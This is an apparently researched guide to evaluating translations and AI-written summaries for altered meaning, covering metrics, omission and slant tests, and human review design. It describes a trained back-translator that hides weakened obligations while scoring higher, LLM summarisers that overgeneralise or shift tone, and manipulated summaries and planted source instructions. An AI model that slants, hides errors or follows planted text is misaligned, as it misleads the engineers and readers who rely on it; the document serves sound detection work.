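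Training made the back-translator hide translation errors. In one Estonian passage, the requirement to collect used oil had been weakened to "should", but the trained model translated it back into English as "must". It had learned the English manuals' usual wording and restored it. In a blind check, Oksanen could see the weakened obligation in all nine of the untrained model's back-translations that he examined, and in none of the nine from the trained model. The back-translator's average COMET score rose from 80.0 to 84.9 with training, so a company that judged it by quality scores would have preferred the trained version, even though it hid more errors.

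The trained checker did much better and caught 97% of the removed conditions. Its failures were mostly changes unlike those in its training data. It never detected a tightening torque's unit being changed from Nm (newton metres) to N, and it caught only 4% to 55% of numbers made ten times smaller, depending on the training run. A simple program that compares numbers and units caught every planted change of both kinds. Excluding removed conditions, using the two together raised detection from 90% to 97%, but they flagged 39% of the harmless edits.

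The low rate of flags on unmodified text is only weak evidence that the checker is reliable. Oksanen, who checked the Finnish results himself, found that only one of 20 flagged passages really differed from the English. The checker had flagged normal Finnish ways of expressing an obligation or a prohibition as errors. Of 20 unflagged passages, one contained an added word and another was a mismatch in the data. In this small sample, flagged passages were no more likely than unflagged ones to contain a real difference. The checker had learned to recognise planted changes in otherwise close translations, but human translators often restructure sentences.

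The test also favoured both models in some ways. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the passages appeared word for word in the training manuals, and both test manuals covered familiar types of machine. Oksanen didn't compare the checker with xCOMET or a large general-purpose model, either of which might catch the errors without this training. He also didn't plant errors that made an obligation stronger, so the results don't show whether the checker would catch "may" turned into "must".

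Oksanen also tried Clef, a model that gives probabilities for fixed answers, to judge whether each back-translation meant the same as the English. Clef usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent, so an LLM judge needs explicit instructions that they are different.

For now, evaluators who want a back-translation should use a general translation system that hasn't been trained on the documents under review. Before training, EuroLLM's back-translations revealed 87% of the planted errors other than removed conditions, close to the trained checker's 90%, but they also led to flags on about a quarter of the unmodified passages.

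### Differences between languages

A check that works in one language may fail in another. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, tested 29 metrics in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. Two native speakers of each language rated how well three systems' translations from English conveyed the meaning and, separately, how well they read.

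All the metrics agreed only modestly with these ratings. The highest correlation for meaning was 0.31, reached by both MetricX-24 and a prompted DeepSeek-V3. COMET scored 0.27 and a version of BLEU 0.21. Nearly every metric correlated more strongly with readability than with meaning. COMET's correlation with readability, for example, was 0.34. This makes the metrics less suited to detecting manipulation, since an adversary will make sure that the altered text reads well.

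Kulkarni and colleagues also deliberately altered good translations and measured how far COMET's score fell. Shuffling nearby words lowered it most. Negating a verb lowered it sharply in Tamil and Telugu but had little effect in the other four languages. An evaluator who had seen the score drop after a negation in Tamil might therefore trust COMET in Hindi, where the same change would probably have little effect.

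The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain such gaps. Hindi has far more than Tamil or Telugu, yet the metrics agreed least with human ratings of Hindi translations, possibly because the Hindi translations were the best of the six, which left smaller differences to detect. The human ratings are also a limitation, since each language had only two annotators, all between 17 and 22 years old.

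At WMT25, some metrics missed failures far more obvious than a missing "not". Several systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric identified translations that a human had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and COMET 42%. For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, the figures were 78%, 39% and 30%. These are best cases because the organisers chose each metric's threshold after seeing the human ratings.

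Choosing a pass mark is a problem even when a metric works reasonably well. *XQ-MEval* (2026) reports that metrics give different scores to translations of equal quality in different languages, and proposes adjusting the scores to a common scale. If an evaluator sets one pass mark for all 20 versions of a manual, it may reject faithful translations in one language and accept altered ones in another. Setting a separate pass mark for each language, using translations that a bilingual reader has found faithful, is safer.

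## Finding omissions, changed certainty and slanted emphasis

Output C ("Seven of nine pumps passed, and the operator says the other two have been replaced") passes a claim-by-claim check but omits one of the three points on the engineer's key-content list, the missing retest. A summary can also mislead by making a finding sound more certain or more general than it was, or by overemphasizing the good news. An evaluator has to check the output against the source and the source against the output to find these faults.

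### Support and coverage

Support is the faithfulness score used in claim-by-claim checks, the share of a summary's claims that the source entails. Coverage starts from the key-content list instead:

coverage = points on the key-content list that the summary conveys ÷ all points on the list

The same tools can measure both. To measure coverage, the summary is used as the source and each point on the list as a claim. A person, an entailment model or an LLM judge then decides whether someone who read only the summary would conclude, for example, that the inspector has not retested the pumps.

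In the table, a claim counts as unsupported if the summary states as fact what the source gives only as the operator's word.

| Summary | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Output B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Output C | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| "Nine pumps were tested." | 1/1 | 0/3 |
| "Two of nine pumps failed; the operator's reported replacements, made in Germany, have had no retest by the inspector." | 3/4 | 3/3 |

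The fourth summary is accurate but useless to the engineer. The fifth contains everything she needs, but also an invented detail. It is better to report support and coverage separately, because averaging them would hide both faults that matter most in the last three rows. C would score 83% and the fifth summary 88%.

### Judging whether an omission is suspicious

Low coverage shows that C doesn't meet the engineer's needs, but not that anyone left out the retest on purpose, because every summary leaves something out. To find out how unusual the omission is, the evaluator can count how many other summaries of the same source, written for the same reader and at the same length, also leave out the retest.

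Suppose 5% of honest summaries drop the retest, while a manipulator working for the operator always does. A manipulated summary is then 20 times as likely as an honest one to lack it (100% ÷ 5%), and seeing the omission multiplies the odds of manipulation by 20:

odds after = odds before × (share of manipulated summaries that drop the point ÷ share of honest summaries that drop it)

If the evaluator initially thought that 1 summary in 100 was manipulated, the odds of manipulation rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. The next table shows how much this probability depends on the initial estimate and on how often honest writers omit the same point.

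| Probability of manipulation beforehand | Afterwards, if 5% of honest summaries drop the point | Afterwards, if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 18% |

A single omission is seldom enough to accuse anyone, but it can justify a closer look or a test of many more outputs from the same system.

The 5% estimate must also be based on enough summaries. If 1 of 20 drops the retest, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 25%, so the omission might multiply the odds by as little as 4. With 5 of 100, the range narrows to 1.6% to 11%, and the multiplier is at least 9. Collecting 100 summaries from people would be expensive, but language models can produce them cheaply.

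The comparison summaries must be free of the manipulation that the evaluator suspects. If the evaluator suspects a service's hidden instructions, the same model running without them is a good comparison. If someone may have tampered with the model itself, the evaluator needs summaries from other models. Neither comparison will help when the source document contains planted instructions, since those can affect every model that reads it. The evaluator should then remove the planted text first or ask people to write the summaries.

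It also matters that the evaluator chose the point before reading the output. If a list has ten points and honest writers drop each one 5% of the time, independently, about 40% of honest summaries will lack at least one. Someone who searches a summary for any unusual omission will nearly always find one.

A common omission can still be serious. If most language models drop the retest because it comes last in the report, its absence from C is weak evidence about the operator, but the engineer still can't use the summary.

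### Comparing certainty, scope and speaker

Some omissions are only a few words long. Output B, for example, omits "the operator says". To catch changes this small, an evaluator pairs each claim with its source sentence and compares four features of the wording.

| Feature | Source | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "The operator says both have been replaced" | "Both have been replaced" |
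| Hedging | "The inspector has not retested them" | "The inspector may not have retested them" |
| Scope | "Nine pumps at the plant were tested and two failed" | "Pumps at the plant often fail" |
| Tense | "Nine pumps at the plant were tested and two failed" | "Two pumps at the plant do not work" |

Software can do a first pass by looking for words such as "may", "suggests", "most" and "according to" that appear in one sentence but not the other. It will flag many faithful paraphrases. For example, "the replacements the operator reports" keeps the attribution without using "says". It will also miss changes between reporting verbs. "The operator claims" and "the operator confirmed" both name the right speaker, but the first makes the replacement sound doubtful and the second makes it sound settled.

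An LLM judge can handle paraphrase better when asked narrow questions, such as who vouches for a claim in each text and how sure that person is. The evaluator should record both added and dropped hedges to distinguish carelessness, where a system makes both changes equally often, from a slant, where it only drops hedges.

### How often models overgeneralise research

The largest test of this kind of change is Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, which compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding broader:

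- It drops the limits on who or what the finding covers. A result about certain patients in one trial becomes a statement about a treatment in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present. Weight-loss surgery that "was associated" with fewer cancers becomes surgery that "is associated" with fewer.
- It turns a description into advice. Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" become a statement that the diet "should be considered".

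Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained at least one of these broader conclusions and the original contained none. They checked only whether the conclusion went beyond the text, not whether it was true or justified. The table gives the results for the newer models, which they tested in March 2025 on 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
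|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Twenty of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion, so a summary could overgeneralise only the other 80. Llama 3.3 overgeneralised 71 of them. In total, broad conclusions rose from 20 in the abstracts to 89 in the summaries. The 39-fold increase that Inside Higher Ed reports for this model is a ratio of odds, not of counts.

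The doubling mentioned earlier, after a request for accuracy, is an average across the models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.3 times. DeepSeek's rate more than doubled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. When the researchers turned off most of the random variation in the models' choice of words, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a commonly used setting.

Summaries can also be narrower than the source. In the test of older models on all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13, so its changes had no consistent slant. Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed 2.

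The study also compares the language models' summaries with human ones, which is rare. Specialists had already summarised the 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Shortening a text evidently doesn't require overgeneralising it. But these were experts writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office might do worse.

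The three signs are not equally serious. Many editors would accept a change from "was associated" to "is associated", and some publications require the present tense, so an evaluator who counts every change of tense as an alteration will get many false alarms. A change from description to advice is harder to excuse, because it can alter what a doctor does. All of these models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how the model in use will perform, though they are a good reason to run the same comparison on it.

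### Comparing tone

A summary can keep every hedge and still sound more positive than its source. The usual check is to run the same sentiment classifier on both texts and compare the labels.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) compared the sentiment of summaries with that of their sources, which were 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over all the models, the summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. Summaries relied heavily on the opening of the source in 10.12% of cases.

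The results by model come from an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), except those for the last two models, which come from Alessa and colleagues' replies to peer reviewers.

| Model | Label changed, reviews | Label changed, interviews | Leaned on opening, reviews | Leaned on opening, interviews |
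|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% | 11.8% | 8.5% |

Press accounts misattribute some of these figures. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives 26.5% as the rate for user reviews, but that is roughly the average for reviews and interviews together. It also says the models gave false answers 60% of the time when asked about products, but in the study that figure was for questions about recent news.

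The published breakdown for the first four models doesn't support ScienceBlog's claim that the models tend to lean positive. Only about 4% of their review summaries changed from neutral or negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. In the interviews, 9% to 13% of summaries changed from negative to neutral, and 7% to 9% from neutral to negative. Frequent label changes in no consistent direction suggest an unreliable summariser or classifier more than a slant.

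### Why sentiment is a poor stand-in for meaning

The classifier's mistakes could account for some of these changes. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. Each comparison uses two labels, one for the source and one for the summary. If mistakes in the two labels were independent, up to 15% of faithful summaries would appear to change sentiment (1 − 0.92²), which is about the rate measured for three of the models on reviews. The real share of such false changes is probably lower, because when the classifier mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way.

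A single label also fits mixed texts badly. In one example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and appearance, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by saying that she is disappointed and will return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the good features, lists the faults and says that she will return the tablet. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the study counts this as a change. Yet the summary seems fair, since returning the tablet is the customer's conclusion. The labels suggest that the summary is more negative than the review, but ScienceBlog describes it as playing down her disappointment.

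Sentiment can also stay the same when the meaning changes. If a summary wrongly says the operator has retested the pumps, or wrongly gives the number of failures as three, the classifier may well return the same label. A sentiment check is useful for finding flattery or hostility, but it can't replace checks of support and coverage.

A peer reviewer of the study by Alessa and colleagues objected that some changes of tone are reasonable editorial choices, and that without human-written summaries for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models' rates of such changes are high. The researchers replied that a summary of a customer's review should always keep the customer's verdict, but agreed that they hadn't compared models with people.

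The honest summaries collected for judging omissions can fill this gap. The evaluator scores them and the suspect summary with the same classifier, preferably using its numerical score instead of three labels, and compares the results. If the pump report is neutral and most honest summaries of it score slightly negative, a positive summary deserves attention, but one that differs from the source by the same amount as the others does not.

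### Checking which parts of the source a summary uses

To measure reliance on the opening, Alessa and colleagues divided each source into three equal parts. Software converted each part and the summary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated how similar each part was to the summary, with 1 as a perfect match. The researchers counted a summary as relying on the opening if its similarity to the first part was more than 0.05 higher than to the middle.

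The average differences were small. For GPT-3.5-turbo's review summaries, the average similarity was 0.848 for the beginning, 0.826 for the middle and 0.825 for the end. The gap between beginning and middle is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers describe the 0.05 threshold as a simple heuristic, and a different threshold would give a different percentage.

This score would probably miss output C, which uses the first two sentences of the pump report and omits the third. The score compares only the beginning with the middle, so a summary that leaves out the end can pass. An evaluator should compare all the parts, or take the pairs of claims and source sentences from the certainty check and note where in the source each sentence appears. If every claim in the summary of a 30-page report comes from the first five pages, someone should read the remaining pages to see what was left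 out.

Uneven use of the source is a reason to check a summary for slant, but it doesn't prove slant. The researchers argued that all parts of an interview are equally relevant. The senior reviewer who assessed the paper disagreed, because a summary would then have no purpose. News reports usually put the most important facts first, so a good summary will draw more on the opening. As with tone, it is better to compare a summary with other summaries of the same source. If few honest summaries of the pump report begin with the seven pumps that passed, C's opening is unusual, and measuring support or coverage would not reveal this.

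Emphasis is harder to judge when the source is a collection of texts, such as all the reviews of one product. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries are built from themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews tend to resemble one another, so they create common themes. If this is right, an adversary could shift a summary by posting many similar reviews, and every claim in it would still be supported by reviews. To detect this, an evaluator would have to check how many separate, credible reviews make each point.

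Alessa and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to cover every part of the text and keep its sentiment, but this did little good. On reviews, the share of changed labels rose from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share of summaries that leaned on the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. On interviews, the share of changed labels fell only from 21.9% to 21.0%.

### How much a change of tone can affect readers

The same study included the purchase experiment described earlier, in which the rates were 84% for summary readers and 52% for review readers. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is an increase of about 60% relative to the 52%. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

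The sample was small, at 70 people, and participants only said what they would buy and spent no money. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers picked summaries with extreme changes of framing. Alessa and colleagues explain in their replies that each summary had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive.

Ordinary summaries would have a much smaller effect. If 4% of review summaries turn positive and each has the full effect of 32 points, purchases across all reviews would rise by little more than one point, and the summaries that turn positive reviews neutral might cancel that out. But a manipulator would try to produce the favourable shift every time the chosen product came up. The 32 points are therefore a better guide to what a successful manipulator could gain than to the harm that ordinary summaries cause.

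## Using human judgement

There is no agreed automatic measure of slant, so evaluators need people to judge whether output C's cheerful opening would mislead the engineer. People also decide cases where checkers disagree, and their ratings are the standard for building and testing checkers. Juraska and colleagues, for example, used human scores from 2024 to choose the best version of MetricX-25, and left the 2021 scores for translations into English out of its training data because those scores were of low quality. A checker trained on ratings by people who missed altered meaning will probably miss it too.

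Human review takes effort to organise, and many researchers skip it. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) looked at 82 conference papers from 2025 on translation models and found no human evaluation in 55 of them.

### Measuring agreement

Evaluators rarely know the correct label for every output, so they usually judge reviewers by how well the reviewers agree with each other. Suppose two reviewers each label the same ten summaries of the pump report as altered or faithful.

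| | Reviewer 2: altered | Reviewer 2: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: altered | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer 1: faithful | 1 | 6 |

They agree on eight of the ten, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each reviewer called 30% of the summaries altered. If they had handed out labels at random at that rate, both would have said "altered" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "faithful" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

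kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer had flagged only one of the ten summaries, and not the same one, they would still have agreed on eight, but not on any altered summary. Chance agreement would have been 82%, and kappa −0.11. Because alterations are usually rare, an agreement rate of 80% means little on its own.

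Ten outputs are also too few for a stable kappa. If Reviewer 2 withdrew the one flag that Reviewer 1 didn't share, kappa would rise from 0.52 to 0.74.

Kappa suits two reviewers who choose between labels. Many studies instead use Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale but can also handle numerical scores and more than two reviewers. Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.667 as too low for even tentative conclusions. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, suggest that this threshold may be unrealistic for something as subjective as translation. When annotators mark error spans, they also choose where each span begins and ends, so *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of alpha that takes these boundaries into account.

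### Overall ratings and preferences

The quickest way to use a reviewer is to ask for one score per output, for example from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that full MQM annotation can cost up to ten times as much per segment. But a single score doesn't show what the reviewer based it on.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tested this with crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. The workers scored 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5. In one version of the task, they saw only the summary and rated how much they liked it. In another, they also saw the article and rated how well the summary covered its important content. Alpha was 0.35 without the article and 0.22 with it.

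Having the article seems to have made little difference to the ratings. The systems' average scores with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93, and the scores with it had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length. Among four workers examined more closely, each person's ratings with the article were closer to their own ratings without it (0.40) than to other people's ratings with it (0.19). A long, fluent summary saying that the inspector has retested the pumps could score well under these conditions. Liu and colleagues asked about important content rather than false statements, so a more direct question might have produced better results.

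Professional translators use overall scores more carefully. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals score translations from 0 to 6 with the source in view, the scores ranked the translation systems in nearly the same order as MQM did. On single segments, the correlation with MQM was only about 0.5. These scores are therefore good enough for choosing a translation system but weak for finding a single altered segment.

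Another simple method is to ask reviewers which of two outputs is better. Kocmi and colleagues report that early research found this easier than scoring accuracy and fluency separately, and that reviewers agreed with each other more. WMT used it from 2008 to 2016. But a preference only ranks outputs, so a reviewer may not notice if both summaries leave out the retest. A reviewer can also prefer a false summary because it reads better.

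Comparisons may be more useful for judging slant if the question is specific. A reviewer who sees output C beside an honest summary can say which one would make her more willing to rely on the new pumps, even if she couldn't put a number on C's slant. None of these studies measured how well people agree on questions like that, so an evaluator would have to test this in a pilot.

### Marking errors

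Error Span Annotation (ESA) collects more detail than a score alone but less than MQM, because annotators don't have to choose a category for each error. The annotator marks each error in a translation, labels it minor or major, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Omitted content leaves no words to mark, so the annotator uses a "missing" tag.

Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA and MQM on English-to-German translations. A typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM, and the MQM specialists earned twice as much per hour as the ESA annotators. Both methods ranked about 95% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as an earlier MQM evaluation by WMT's annotators.

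Agreement on individual errors is much lower. Almaghout and colleagues used F1 to compare the errors human annotators marked in two public collections. A score of 1 would mean that the annotators marked the same errors.

| What the annotators had to agree on | MQM, two language pairs (2023) | ESA, 14 language pairs (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, with at least one character in common | 0.51 | 0.45 |
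| A major error | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| A minor error | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| An omission | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| That a segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The columns cover different texts and languages, so they don't show which method is better. Most segments were long, which partly explains why MQM annotators so rarely agreed that one was free of errors. The omission figures are a particular concern when checking for altered meaning, because two people reading the same translation often disagree about whether something is missing. It is safer to ask them about each point on a key-content list than to wait for them to notice a gap.

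Annotators often disagree even with their own earlier judgements. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work two months later, only about 30% of the errors overlapped with ones they had marked before. Their annotators found 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's had found 3.37 per segment in the same translations. A report of no errors therefore depends heavily on the annotator.

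The same study gives some idea of how often annotators overlook an alteration. In some segments, the researchers replaced a few words with random ones, turning, for example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators marked the random words 56% of the time and MQM annotators 76%. ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, so some of them evidently noticed the damage without marking it. A fluent change, such as a missing "not", is presumably harder to notice than random words, but the test didn't include fluent changes.

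Some newer methods aim to make annotators more thorough. Almaghout and colleagues cite research by Song and others in which people who marked errors in two translations side by side agreed with each other more than people who marked each translation separately. This could help with altered meaning, because "has retested" stands out when "has not retested" is next to it. They also cite work by Zouhar and others in which annotators who started from errors marked by an AI system marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 for people working without help.

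That study also cut costs by 24% by not sending people the segments in which the AI found no errors. An evaluator who suspects manipulation shouldn't do this, for the same reason as with WMT's error-free labels. Reviewers should probably finish their own marking before they see the AI's, so that they don't just confirm its list.

### Matching facts

For summaries, Liu and colleagues replaced the overall rating with a series of yes-or-no questions. They split each reference summary into atomic content units, which are single facts with just enough context to make sense. Crowd workers decided whether each fact appeared in the summary being evaluated. The score is similar to coverage, except that the facts come from the reference summary instead of a list of key content.

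Alpha for these judgements was 0.75, far above the figures for overall ratings. The task is split up precisely because narrower questions make agreement easier. Preparing the facts takes the most work. To build their benchmark, RoSE, the researchers wrote about 21,800 facts themselves and spent more than 150 hours on annotation. Once the facts exist, however, evaluators can reuse them for every new summary of the same source.

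Like coverage, this score does not account for additions, so reviewers have to check the summary's own claims separately. It also depends on the reference. If the reference leaves out the retest, output C will score 1. Reviewers can avoid this problem by taking the facts from a key-content list based on the source.

### Professionals and crowd workers

How much expertise reviewers need depends on what they are judging. In WMT's 2020 evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation, crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last of nine. The professional translators in the study by Freitag and colleagues ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. Many automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did.

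The crowd workers were at a disadvantage because they compared each translation with a reference and never saw the source. But they also did poorly in a fairer comparison on English-to-German, where they and the professionals used the same 0-to-6 scale. The professionals' average scores for the ten sets of translations ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, barely distinguishing the worst machine translation from the best human one. Freitag and colleagues also cite earlier research in which crowd workers were more tolerant of subtle errors.

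Professional annotators differ in how strictly they mark errors. Six of them annotated the Chinese-to-English translations with MQM, and each had a similar mix of texts and systems. The strictest gave 26% more error points than average, and the most lenient gave 29% fewer. If the strictest had reviewed all of one system's output and the most lenient all of another's, the first system would have looked much worse even if the translations were equally good.

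Liu and colleagues' results show that crowd workers can be reliable when the question is simple enough. Any careful reader can tell whether a summary mentions that the inspector hasn't retested the pumps. But deciding whether a German translation weakens an obligation requires someone who knows both languages well, and a summary of a medical trial may need a reviewer who knows the field.

### What disagreement means

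In the kappa example, the two reviewers disagreed about two summaries. Suppose these were output B, which states the operator's claim as fact, and output C. A majority vote with a third reviewer would settle both cases but hide the reasons for the disagreement.

Sometimes one reviewer has been careless. Almaghout and colleagues collected two independent rounds of MQM annotations for translations from English into Hindi and Thai, and agreement between the rounds was negative or close to zero. In each language, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that one round was flawed.

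When a model's scores differ from the human annotations, that is a reason to check the annotations again, but not to discard them. In another part of the study, the task was to translate English into Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators correctly scored these translations 0, as their instructions required. The language models had similar instructions but gave them high scores.

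The Egyptian Arabic translations also show that high agreement can be misleading. Alpha between the human annotators was above 0.90, mainly because native speakers easily recognise the wrong variety of Arabic. The same annotators might not agree as closely about a subtle change of meaning.

Disagreement over output B more likely comes from vague instructions. One reviewer may think that leaving out "the operator says" changes the meaning, while another considers it normal shortening, even though both have read the source correctly. The evaluator needs to decide whether attribution matters to the engineer, add that decision to the instructions, and have both reviewers recheck every output the new rule affects.

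Reviewers may still disagree about output C even after the instructions are clear. Suppose both record that the retest is missing, which fails the output, but differ on whether leading with the seven working pumps is misleading. Competent, honest writers could differ on that too. The evaluator should report the split, because a majority vote would make the question look settled. A split on one output is weak evidence of slant, but the evidence is much stronger if most reviewers repeatedly find the same system's outputs too favourable.

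To tell these cases apart, the evaluator can ask each reviewer to give a reason and quote the relevant words, then show each the other's answer. A careless reviewer will usually admit missing something. If the reviewers applied different rules, the instructions need revising. If they agree on the facts and the rules but still disagree on the verdict, both verdicts are probably acceptable.

Dropping disputed outputs is a poor solution when searching for manipulation, because they may be the ones that matter most. Before reporting how well their annotators agreed, Kulkarni and colleagues removed the 225 of their 5,400 summaries and translations on which the annotators disagreed most. That makes sense when the aim is a consistent benchmark.

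### Designing a review

A review of the pump summaries could work like this:

1. The reviewer reads the whole source and the key-content list.
2. The reviewer receives one summary, without knowing which system or person wrote it. Summaries from the suspect system are mixed with others in random order.
3. For each point on the list, the reviewer records whether the summary conveys, omits or changes it, and quotes the words that show this.
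4. The reviewer marks anything in the summary that the source doesn't support.
5. The reviewer answers a question about the overall impression, such as "Would this summary make the engineer more willing to use the new pumps than the source would?"
6. Only then does the reviewer give an overall score.

Reviewers need the whole source because some words, such as "them" in the pump report's last sentence, are unclear on their own. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) starts from the same problem, that raters who see isolated sentences can't detect errors that depend on the surrounding text.

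Hiding a summary's author from reviewers matters even more when someone suspects manipulation, because a reviewer who knows the operator paid for the summary tends to find slant in it. Each reviewer should also see outputs from every system, as in the study by Freitag and colleagues, so that a strict reviewer affects all systems equally.

The reviewer gives the overall score last, with the errors already in mind. Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA in this order for the same reason. A reviewer who gave the score first might base it on style and then judge the details too leniently.

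At least two people should review each output independently, with a third to examine their reasons when they disagree. Two reviewers can both miss the same change, so their agreement doesn't measure how well they catch alterations. The evaluator can test this by planting alterations in summaries already known to be faithful, changing one thing in each, such as deleting "not", dropping "the operator says" or removing the sentence about the retest. Changes like these are a better test than random words because they resemble what a manipulator would do.

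If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted alterations, the hit rate is 80%, but with so few alterations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The evaluator should also measure how often the reviewer wrongly flags faithful summaries. Breaking the results down by type of alteration helps too, because a reviewer who catches every deleted "not" but misses most dropped attributions needs better instructions on attribution.

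Two reviewers who each catch 80% of alterations would together catch 96% if their misses were independent (1 − 0.2²). In practice they will catch fewer, because an alteration that one person overlooks is often hard for others to see too. Their combined catch rate can be measured directly by giving both reviewers the same planted alterations.

Reviewers should know that the set contains some planted alterations, but not how many or where. No reviewer should see both the original and the altered version of a summary, because the difference would reveal the alteration. The evaluator has to exclude the altered summaries before reporting results about the system.

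A test for screening annotators can be too easy to be useful. Kulkarni and colleagues judged annotators by how often their ratings on a five-point scale came within one point of the average rating from five other people. Their ratings did so between 76% and 93% of the time, but someone who answered 3 every time would pass whenever the average was between 2 and 4. Testing annotators on planted alterations avoids this problem because the right answer is known in advance.

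How much text reviewers should read depends on what they are trying to find out. To check a single important document, they should read all of it, because a reviewer who sees only three sentences from a long report could easily miss the one that someone changed. For comparing translation systems, Freitag and colleagues found that rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents was more efficient than rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

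Comparing systems takes far more work. Freitag and colleagues estimated that evaluators would need about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German, and 3,700 for Chinese to English, to reliably reproduce the study's ranking of translation systems. Liu and colleagues found that when two summarization systems differed only slightly in quality, a review of 100 articles had about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, and a review of 500 had about a 50% chance. A review of 100 summaries could therefore easily miss a slight slant, even with careful reviewers.

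## Testing many outputs for a consistent slant

Honest summaries of the same report vary in how favourable they sound, so one flattering summary is weak evidence of a slant. This variation tends to cancel out over hundreds of summaries, while a slant moves the average in one direction. An evaluator can therefore measure a slant over many outputs even when it is undetectable in any one of them.

### How many outputs to collect

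Suppose an evaluator scores inspection reports and their summaries from 0 (very unfavourable to the plant's operator) to 1 (very favourable), then subtracts each report's score from its summary's. Suppose also that these differences average 0 for an unslanted summariser and 0.05 for a slanted one. If both sets of differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 60% of the slanted summariser's summaries will be more favourable than their reports, compared with 50% of the unslanted one's, so a single summary is almost no help in telling the two apart.

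The number of pairs needed to detect the slant is:

pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ average shift)²

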